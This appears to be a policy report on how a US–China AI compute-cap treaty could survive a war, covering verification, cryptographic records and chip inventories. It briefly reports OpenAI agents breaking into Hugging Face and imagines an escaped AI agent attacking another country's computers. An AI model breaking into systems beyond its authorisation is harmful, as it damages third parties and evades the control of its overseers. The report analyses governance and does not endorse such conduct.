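The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, like the members of the League's Supervisory Commission. The Netherlands and South Korea have led separate talks on military AI, which produced non-binding declarations in favour of human control.

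President Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord has no foreign party, so a war with China would not suspend it.

The United States and China have no AI treaty, only a few political commitments. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In September they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that both governments announced the channel, though China did not fully adopt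 Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

The White House published few details about the channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that it had no start date, and the news site Arab48 (2026) that the announcement named no agency to run it or types of incident that would trigger its use. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side would use it to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test models before release. Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen that month, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

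| Text or arrangement | War clause | Suspension | Withdrawal notice | Defence exemption | Records | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | None | None | 12 months | None, but lighter checks at sensitive sites | Chip register, updated at least every 90 days | Technical body |
| Finke's outline | None | None | 4 months | None | Not specified | An organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit |
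| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, main recommendations | None | None | None given | None, covers military models | Reports from cloud providers | National institutes |
| Council of Europe convention | None | None | About 3 months | Defence outside its scope | Reports by parties | Council of Europe secretariat |
| Network of national institutes | None | None | None | None | Each institute's own | Each institute's own |
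| US–China dialogue and channel | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published | None named |

### What could lie dormant

The MIRI draft would leave the most to preserve because it provides for a register and an international staff, but nobody has adopted it. The Council of Europe convention has a secretariat that could keep working during a Pacific war, although its files would contain nothing about Chinese data centres. The national institutes could also keep working and retain expertise useful for a later agreement, but they have no shared obligations to revive.

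The US–China channel connects the right countries and would take very little to maintain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that each government would need some technical staff and a domestic system that made AI companies report serious incidents. He thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without authorisation. Each government could maintain its own staff and reporting system through a war, and their records would help the two governments resume contact.

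Messages sent through the channel would be harder to trust during the war. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Beijing might believe an American warning in peacetime that an escaped agent was attacking Chinese hospitals by mistake, but in wartime it would have good reason to suspect that the warning was a cover story for a deliberate attack. The message could still be worth sending if it contained technical details that helped China stop the agent, but those details might also expose American secrets. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, and that its durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

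Recent history suggests that even a peacetime crisis could close a channel between the United States and China. In August 2022 China cancelled several lines of military contact with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Xi and Biden agreed to restore them in November 2023. Officials could start talking again without ratifying anything or counting any equipment first.

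## A dormancy and revival protocol for an AI agreement

No existing draft contains a procedure for carrying an AI agreement through a war. The following protocol draws on evidence from older treaties, wartime secretariats and interrupted inspections, and on current research on verifying AI agreements. No source proposes it as a whole, and its time limits are judgements that negotiators could change. It assumes that the United States and China have signed a compute cap with the MIRI draft's thresholds, and that three states likely to stay neutral, such as Switzerland, Brazil and Kenya, have agreed to help run it.

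### The model clause

1. If the armed forces of the two Parties fight each other on seven consecutive days, either Party may suspend this Agreement by written notice to the Depositary, which informs the other Party within 24 hours.
2. The notice names the obligations that the Party is suspending. No Party may suspend this clause.
3. During a suspension, each Party preserves its records, keeps a log of its AI chips and large training runs, and deposits a sealed commitment to that log every 90 days. It does not publish or transfer the weights of any model trained above the cap.
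4. Neither Party seizes the Secretariat's staff, funds or archives, or asks it where the other Party keeps its chips.
5. A suspension ends 30 days after a ceasefire takes effect. It also ends 12 months after the notice, unless the Party renews it while fighting continues. From the seventh day of a ceasefire, neither Party starts a training run above the cap.
6. The Agreement's duration, its notice periods and the Secretariat's terms of office stop running during a suspension.
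7. The cap returns at the level given by the updating rule in the Annex.
8. A training run that a Party conducted during a suspension and disclosed in its log is not a breach.

### Trigger and notice

The trigger is a fact, as in the landmine convention, rather than a government's opinion of its own danger. Requiring seven days of fighting would exclude a collision between two ships or an exchange of fire around a reef. The fighting counts regardless of who started it, so neither government has to establish who the aggressor was before it can act.

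A government under attack will not leave enemy inspectors in its data centres for a week. Either side should therefore be able to send them home on the first day, while the cap stays in force for the rest of the week. The wait would do a belligerent little harm, because it could catch up quickly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Unfortunately, that speed would also let a government cheat during the week without anyone noticing.

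A state that wanted to escape the cap could keep a skirmish going until the eighth day. The losses from the fighting might not deter a government that already wanted the war.

In 1939 every belligerent suspended the whole naval treaty, so the two powers would probably suspend everything they could. The model clause therefore keeps the duties in paragraphs 3 and 4 in force whatever the notice contains, and neutral parties remain bound unless they can show that the suspension has harmed them.

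### What stays binding

The cap, the inspections and the reports to the other side stop. A government can carry out the remaining duties at home without letting anyone in or trusting the enemy. The ban on publishing model weights is the least burdensome, since publication would give the model to the enemy too. A secret transfer to an ally would be harder to detect than publication.

The protocol sets no wartime ceiling, although some drafters would want one, perhaps at a hundred times the peacetime cap. It leaves the ceiling out because neither side could check whether the other was complying. A government that kept to the ceiling would have to assume that its enemy had not, and would then have a strong reason to exceed it too.

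Each power should also keep a contact point for warnings about dangerous AI failures. Enemies may distrust such warnings, but a telephone and a few technical staff cost almost nothing.

### The secretariat in wartime

The secretariat would have its main seat in Switzerland and a second site in Brazil with copies of everything. Its charter would be a separate treaty, which makes it more likely to survive. The charter would also let essential staff relocate without moving the official seat.

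The parties would fund the agreement's wartime core in advance. Suppose the core has 60 people and costs $250,000 a year per person, including offices and security. Five years would cost $75 million, roughly the price of 2,400 H100s in 2025. Two neutral central banks could each hold half the money and release a fixed sum every year. A director who changed sides then could not move the fund, and one host country could not freeze all of it out of fear.

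Americans and Chinese should both work there in peacetime, because each government will trust the records more if its own people helped compile them. But either government might recall its nationals or pressure them. No essential wartime task should therefore depend on an American or Chinese official, and during the fighting neither country's officials should have access to information about the other's sites. Those who leave could join a reserve list of inspectors, like the roster that let inspections in Iraq restart within weeks.

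In wartime, the staff would maintain the archives, receive the sealed commitments, pass on accident warnings, train reserve inspectors and keep inspection methods up to date. They could also estimate each country's chip stock from trade figures and company accounts, but should publish only national totals, since a list of buildings would help an enemy choose targets for air strikes. They would refuse every request for the other side's locations, including requests that were routine before the war.

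Written rules will not protect a small office from a determined great power. If either belligerent threatened Switzerland, the Swiss might hand over the files. The office therefore needs to keep the records in a form that is nearly useless to anyone who seizes them.

### What to record

| Record | What it contains | Use after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Type, quantity, serial numbers, location and connections of chips, with later moves and losses | Baseline for the count |
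| Declared training runs | Code, a description of the data, estimated operations, dates and saved copies of the model | Checking what the chips did |
| Test results | The tests, their versions and each model's scores | Judging whether the cap is still low enough |
| Model fingerprints | A short code calculated from each model's weights | Recognising a declared model |
| Inspection methods | Photographs of seals, equipment settings, software and procedures | Letting new inspectors repeat old checks |

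A model fingerprint can prove that a file is identical to one declared before the war, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. Inspectors could also store a model's answers to a fixed set of questions and later check whether another model's answers closely resemble them, although further training could disguise the resemblance.

### Sealing a record with a hash

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same one.

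A hash also lets a government commit to a record without revealing it. Suppose China has 4,200 chips at a site the Americans already know about. It writes the number in its log and deposits only the hash of that entry. An American analyst who guessed the format could hash every number up to 100,000 on a laptop in about a second and see which one matched. China therefore adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret, before calculating the hash. With a 256-bit salt, the analyst would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. After the war, China reveals the entry and the salt. Inspectors hash the two together, and a match shows that China has not changed the entry since the deposit.

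*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes such commitments for North Korea, which might refuse to declare its nuclear sites because the declaration would be a target list. North Korea would hash the entry for each site, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one string remains, and publish only that string. To reveal one site later, it would disclose that site's entry and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the published string. Those hashes disclose nothing about the other sites.

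Their structure has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, including the empty ones. If the Americans suspected a particular building, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there by revealing 18 hashes. A similar grid covering mainland China would have about eight million points, but a proof for one point would need only 24 hashes.

This answers much of the objection that a chip register is a target list, if the parties change the MIRI draft's peacetime rule, which gives both governments all the information. Under the protocol, each government would disclose national totals and reveal locations only as inspections came due. After several years of peace, inspectors would still have visited most large sites, and satellites can find the biggest anyway, so the hashes would mainly protect smaller sites and chips that a government moved after the fighting began.

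The wartime log also needs reliable dates. Philippe and colleagues have inspectors give the host a random number to include in its commitment, which proves that the host made the commitment after receiving the number. If the secretariat issued a new number every 90 days and recorded when each deposit arrived, neither power could write the whole war's log in advance or invent it after the ceasefire.

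*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that links successive commitments so that a state cannot rewrite an old entry undetected. The system also combines American and Russian hash functions, so that the result stays secure if either one does. A US-Chinese version could use SM3, China's own standard. The research team showed the State Department a prototype of the warhead system in 2023.

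These methods can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that it was true or complete. If China had written 3,000 instead of 4,200, the hash would still have matched. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system depends on accurate data. They argue that the United States and Russia keep accurate warhead databases because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous. That argument is weaker for chips, because losing track of a chip isn't dangerous.

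Commitments make lying harder, because a government has to choose its false figures before it knows what evidence will survive the war. They also prevent the government from reading the enemy's log first and adjusting its own to match.

### Splitting the key

A government could still destroy its log, or claim that a bomb had done so. Every 90 days, each power would therefore deposit an encrypted backup of everything in the log except chip locations at both of the secretariat's sites. Five holders would share the key, and any three of them together could open the backups.

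The method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 9. The system picks a random parabola that has the value 9 at zero, such as y = 2x² + 4x + 9, and gives each holder one point on it:

| Holder | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 15 |
| China | 2 | 25 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 39 |
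| Brazil | 4 | 57 |
| Kenya | 5 | 79 |

The United States, China and Switzerland can recover the key by hand. Their shares rise by 10 and then by 14, so the steps grow by 4. The step before the 10 must have been 6, so the key is the first share, 15, minus 6, which is 9. Two holders cannot do this, because parabolas with many different values at zero pass through any two points. Real systems use keys of up to 78 digits and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so two holders learn nothing about the key.

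| Holders who cooperate | Number of such groups | Can they open the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Both belligerents | 1 | No |
| One belligerent and one neutral | 6 | No |
| Two neutrals | 3 | No |
| Both belligerents and one neutral | 3 | Yes |
| One belligerent and two neutrals | 6 | Yes |
| All three neutrals | 1 | Yes |

Any three or more of the five parties could open the archive. A belligerent that captured the Swiss site would have the encrypted files and at most two shares, including its own. To decrypt the files, it would need to coerce a second neutral, and even then it would not learn where the chips were. If both belligerents refused to cooperate after the war, the three neutrals could still open the archive.

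Requiring only two of the five shares would let a belligerent open the archive by coercing one neutral. Requiring four would prevent the neutrals from acting alone, and the loss of any two shares would lock the archive permanently. Three is a reasonable compromise, although a power that considers all three neutrals friendly to its enemy will not accept it. Because whoever splits the key sees all of it, the two governments would need to generate it together on equipment that both have examined, and then destroy that equipment.

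### Restart without a peace treaty

The countdown to revival starts at a ceasefire because a peace treaty may take years or never come. If the fighting fades without a formal ceasefire, the suspension lapses at the end of its current 12-month term, since neither side can renew it unless fighting continues. If war resumes for seven days, either power can suspend the agreement again without negotiation.

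| Days after the ceasefire | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Contact points open, and the secretariat recalls its reserve inspectors |
| 7 | First meeting at the neutral seat, and no new training runs above the cap |
| 14 | Both powers open their wartime logs, except for chip locations |
| 30 | The updated cap binds both powers, and inspectors enter sites with more than 10,000 H100s |
| 40 | Inspections reach sites with more than 1,000 |
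| 130 | Inspections reach sites with more than 100, and the secretariat issues a provisional baseline |
| About 760 | Inspections reach the remaining clusters above 16 |

The last four steps are spaced to match the deadlines of one day, 10 days, 100 days and two years in Scher and colleagues' plan for finding chips when an agreement first takes effect. The steps start with the largest clusters because these hold most of the chips and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues assume that governments have prepared in advance and don't discuss bomb damage, so the later dates could easily slip. Whether even this pace would be fast enough depends on how much of the critical period the war has used up.

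One power might accept the cap on day 30 and still refuse inspectors, as Iran did after the attacks on its nuclear sites. The other power could then suspend its own obligations for 30 days at a time until inspections began. This would give the refusing government a reason to admit inspectors, though a weak one if it is ahead in AI.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start by calculating how many chips a country should have. Suppose it had two million H100-equivalents before the war, then made 600,000 and lost 150,000 during it. The total should be 2.45 million. If inspectors find 2.43 million, the gap of less than 1% would be acceptable in most inventories, but the missing 20,000 chips could exceed the cap in about 14 hours.

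The starting figure may be wrong by more than that. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Wartime production would need its own check. For this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests documents that trace each component through the supply chain and inventory audits at the factories.

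Inspectors can't examine every chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends visiting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks, which also protects trade secrets. If one chip in a hundred at a large site were a dummy, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one dummy.

The inspector still has to recognise a genuine chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching a chip on to verify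 its identity using a secret key built into it.

They also propose random return requests, in which an inspector picks a serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy. The burden is small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 processors found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. Former enemies may have no embassies in each other's countries, so the chips could go to a neutral country's embassy instead.

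Chips can also show roughly where they are by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A network of such servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method works only for chips that are installed and connected, and owners can distort the timing by rerouting traffic or using private fibre. Avellar and Grunewald still rate it highly effective, but they mainly consider companies that evade American export controls. A government that controls its own telephone network would be much harder to monitor this way.

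Until inspectors can travel safely, data centre staff could carry a camera through the site while a remote inspector tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video.

### Accounting for computation and models

After counting the chips, inspectors would check what the chips had computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

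Sensors would be most useful if they recorded throughout the war. The peacetime agreement could require power meters at declared sites, with their readings kept sealed, like the camera recordings in Iran, until the ceasefire. Inspectors could then compare the readings with the log. They could also rerun samples of the logged work on a small cluster that both governments had physically secured, so that neither had to hand its models to the other.

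However, Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware methods until research advances considerably. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they are. Just after a war, a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret data centre would look like a traitor to most of her neighbours.

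A government could also break the cap several times over with activity too small for Baker and colleagues' methods to detect reliably. Those methods are designed to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, but even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap.

The protocol also needs a rule for models that a power trained above the cap during the suspension. The Washington Naval Treaty had no such rule for warships. Paragraph 8 lets each power declare its wartime models without penalty and keep them, provided it runs them only in monitored data centres and limits further training to 10²³ operations, the figure that Scher and colleagues set for models older than their agreement. The secretariat would test the models for dangerous abilities without giving the other power access. The protocol does not require deletion, which would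 be impossible to verify and would give both governments a reason to hide the models.

This leniency rewards whoever trained the most during the war, and a government that expected it might train more. But a harsher rule would probably restrain only a government that intended to be honest. A government might also refuse to submit a military model for testing, and the other would then have to decide whether a partial account was better than none.

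### Updating the cap

Training methods would keep improving during a suspension, so the Annex could divide the cap by three for each year that it lasted, to match the estimated yearly gain. After a three-year war:

new cap = 10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations

The formula would apply unless both powers agreed on something else. This default matters because each has a veto. If the cap stayed at its old level until they agreed on a new one, the power that preferred a loose limit could block a change by prolonging the talks.

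But the formula would also let sixteen H100s, the largest unregistered cluster, reach the new cap in 27 days instead of two years. To restore the two-year margin, the parties would have to register every cluster with more than 0.6 of an H100's computing power, even single chips, and no inspectorate could do that. After a war of this length, a cap on computation might therefore still restrain large projects but not small ones, and the parties would have to rely more on controlling how people use existing models.

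The factor of three is also only an estimate of past progress. War could speed up research or scatter the researchers, and each side would keep its best methods secret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* observes that rules that are easy to verify tend to measure danger less accurately. A formula is easy to verify, so it is a sensible starting point for day 30, before any testing has been done. By day 130, the secretariat could have trained small models with the methods both sides had disclosed, tested them, and proposed a better number. If either power vetoed the proposal, the formula would stand.

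## Whether revival would come too late

A cap that resumed 30 days after a ceasefire would do no good if the critical period had ended during the war. Revival comes in time only if the war and the delay after the ceasefire together are shorter than the time that was left in the critical period when the war began.

At the short end of the range, the war lasts six months and the cap returns one month after the ceasefire, as the protocol intends, leaving seven months without the cap. At the long end, the war lasts 24 months and the cap returns 14 months after the ceasefire, leaving 38 months without it. Germany waited about 14 months between the 1918 armistice and the entry into force of the Treaty of Versailles. Drafters can try to shorten the lag but can do very little about the length of the war, so even a one-month lag would leave 25 months without the cap in the long case.

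### How long wars last

Free Range Stats' *Durations of wars* (2026), a blog analysis by a self-described amateur in military history, uses the Correlates of War dataset of wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war lasted 139 days, but a few very long wars raised the mean to 408. The shortest was the four-day war between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest, a phase of the Vietnam War, lasted more than ten years. About a third of the wars lasted more than 261 days and about 13% more than 1,141 days, as inferred from the same figures. A six-month war is therefore slightly longer than the median, and a 24-month war is long but not rare.

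A war that has already lasted a while will probably last longer still. Among wars that reached 74 days, the median total length was 261 days, and 80% lasted between 95 and 1,752 days. A blog made this calculation in May 2026 for the American and Israeli war on Iran. It counted the war as ongoing despite a ceasefire because the blockade had not ended. The median estimate for the war's end was mid-November, when the war was still deadlocked.

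These data are rough. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) reports that more than 30% of the dataset's 95 wars need a correction to at least one key entry, such as who took part or who won. The median war between states after 1945 lasted less than three months, according to a figure from the political scientists Fearon and Laitin relayed by a blog, Monotonous Menagerie (2012). The blog also relays an estimate that about two-thirds of interstate wars end in negotiated settlements. That is encouraging because a mutual cap needs two governments that can still bargain.

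Most of these wars involved much weaker states than the United States and China. Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, defines a great-power war as one with at least one great power on each side and an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. The table lists eight conflicts since 1815 that broadly fit this definition, but omits the foreign intervention in Russia's civil war. It counts the months from the first fighting or declaration of war between great powers to the armistice or final surrender.

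| War | Main great powers on opposite sides | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 1854–56 | Britain and France, Russia | 23 |
| Italy, 1859 | France, Austria | 2½ |
| Germany, 1866 | Prussia, Austria | 1½ |
| France, 1870–71 | Prussia, France | 6 |
| First World War | Germany, Britain, France, Russia and others | 51 |
| Mongolian border, 1939 | Soviet Union, Japan | 4 |
| Second World War | Germany, Japan, Britain, Soviet Union, United States and others | 72 |
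| Korea, from China's entry in 1950 | United States, China | 33 |

Four of the wars ended within about six months, and the other four lasted almost two years or more. Eight wars are too few to show that this gap is real, but it is a reason to distrust the average. The median is about 14 months, and none of the wars ended close to that point.

Great-power wars do not seem to be getting much longer or shorter. Levy, in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, found that they became more serious over five centuries in every respect except duration. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, a statistical study of wars from 1816 to 1992, found initial support for the idea that wars last longer on average when the world has more major centres of power. Wars might therefore be shorter in a world dominated by two powers, but this is thin evidence for predicting the length of any one war. None of the eight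 wars was between two nuclear-armed states, and both sides in such a war would have a strong reason to stop early.

### What seven or 38 months of progress could mean

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take professionals two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

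Task length has been doubling about every four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used doubling-time estimates of 4 and 4.5 months in April, down from 5.5. METR's first study, which covered models from 2019 onward, found a doubling time of about seven months. Over *t* lost months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months.

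The result means little without a starting point, which is also disputed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that AI inside OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes.

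| | 7 months lost | 38 months lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubling every 4 months** | 3.4-fold | 720-fold |
| Starting from one working week | 3.4 weeks | About 14 years |
| Starting from 16 minutes | 54 minutes | About 5 working weeks |
| **Doubling every 7 months** | 2-fold | 43-fold |
| Starting from one working week | 2 weeks | 43 weeks |
| Starting from 16 minutes | 32 minutes | About 11½ hours |

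After the short war, both governments would face AI that was stronger than before but still recognisable in kind. After the long one, they might face a system that could do 14 years of a programmer's work, or only a day's. A quick restart that reduced the long war's lag to one month would cut growth at the faster rate almost tenfold, from 720-fold to 76-fold, though 76-fold growth would still be a great deal of progress.

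These figures are too uncertain to serve as predictions. A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks, and the best models had begun to solve the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

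Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR revised its test in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for its successor, GPT-5, by 55%. Over 38 months, growth would be about 130-fold at the old doubling time and about 455-fold at the new one.

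In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal puts the doubling time in that update at 3.6 months. But the models did much worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

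Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is widening. He finds that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's own figures still show fast improvement. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its AI agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Although self-reported, these figures bear more directly on the critical period than a general coding test does, because a compute cap is meant to prevent an AI that can do AI research without people.

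### Forecasts of the critical period

A second piece of evidence comes from METR, which published its findings on 5 November 2026 after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress but had little confidence in that conclusion.

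Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts, mainly because of that report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to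 the acceleration they now infer from METR's report, so they had recently underestimated the pace of progress by quite a lot.

Other forecasters are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He considers it realistic but unlikely that people could lose control of the future during 2027. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect a few years. Scher and colleagues cite median expert forecasts from 2025 that put automated AI research between 2028 and 2033. Naam gives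 no date, but if he is right about real work, the early forecasts are wrong.

If a war began in December 2026, the cap would return in July 2027 in the short case, before most of these dates, and in February 2030 in the long case, after most of them.

These dates cannot be treated as the end of the critical period, because a superhuman AI researcher might begin the hardest part of it. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a working compute cap would be one. If the two powers signed a cap in 2027 and went to war in 2030, the frontier might have barely advanced for three years, which would leave more time. But both would have more chips than in 2027, better training methods, and whatever models existed before the cap, so either could make up the lost progress faster than it could have made that progress without the cap.

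### Whether war would slow AI or speed it up

A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced AI chips. Companies make some elsewhere, including in Arizona, but new factories take years to build and depend on equipment and memory chips from several other countries. Large data centres are also easy targets because they need as much electricity as a city, and an enemy can cut off the supply without hitting the building.

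Chips already in place would keep working. Suppose that before the war, the computation available for training grew fourfold each year and better methods added a threefold yearly gain, for a combined improvement of 12 times a year. If no new chips arrived, the yearly improvement would fall to three times, which on a logarithmic scale is a little under half the peacetime pace. Progress could be slower than that, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Progress could also jump at first if a government took over the chips that serve chatbots and used them for training.

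Researchers disagree about what has been driving AI progress, which partly determines how much a chip shortage would slow it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a war that cut off chips and money would slow AI considerably. But existing data centres could keep progress going for some time if AI systems are now doing much of the work to improve their successors.

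Mobilisation, by contrast, would tend to speed up AI development. In the Second World War, American production of penicillin rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, after the government organised companies to make it. AI developers have less room for such a jump, because they already spend far more each year than the Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. A government could still give them priority for electricity, override planning rules and merge rival teams.

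It could also take staff away from safety work. At OpenAI, the time that researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A defence ministry that wanted a model by spring might reverse that rise. AI systems could then become more dangerous even if their abilities improved no faster, and a calculation based on task length would not measure that added danger.

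Secrecy could slow AI development by preventing researchers in different companies from learning from each other, but it would also end visits like METR's to Anthropic. Each government would then have to guess at the other's progress and might assume the worst. Secrecy also might not preserve a lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher.

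The table gives the months of peacetime progress that each war would use up if AI advanced at half, normal or double speed until the ceasefire and at normal speed afterwards.

| Pace of AI during the fighting | 6-month war, 1-month lag | 24-month war, 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Half the peacetime pace | 4 months | 26 months |
| Peacetime pace | 7 months | 38 months |
| Double the peacetime pace | 13 months | 62 months |

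If three years of the critical period remained when war broke out, a revived cap would cover ten months of it after the long war in the slow version and none in the others. After the short war, it would cover at least 23 months in every version. The pace of wartime research therefore matters mainly in long wars, and there is no good way to estimate that pace in advance.

### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War began, so governments had no time to agree on limits even if they had wanted any. The US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of its bomb project in September 1942. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first test were shorter than the long case above.

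The war did not speed up nuclear research in every country. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted Soviet research, and its leading physicist, Igor Kurchatov, went to work on protecting ships from magnetic mines. Stalin approved restarting the research in September 1942, but the project stayed small until Hiroshima. Germany decided in 1942 against an all-out attempt to build a bomb. War can evidently speed up research in a country that is safe from invasion and has money to spare, and stop it in one fighting for its territory.

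The victors then tried to control the new weapon. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. An American committee whose advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the bomb laboratory, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries would have no legitimate reason to run such plants themselves, so if one seized a plant or built its own, the others would have a clear warning.

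Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his delegate, presented an altered version to the commission on 14 June 1946. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

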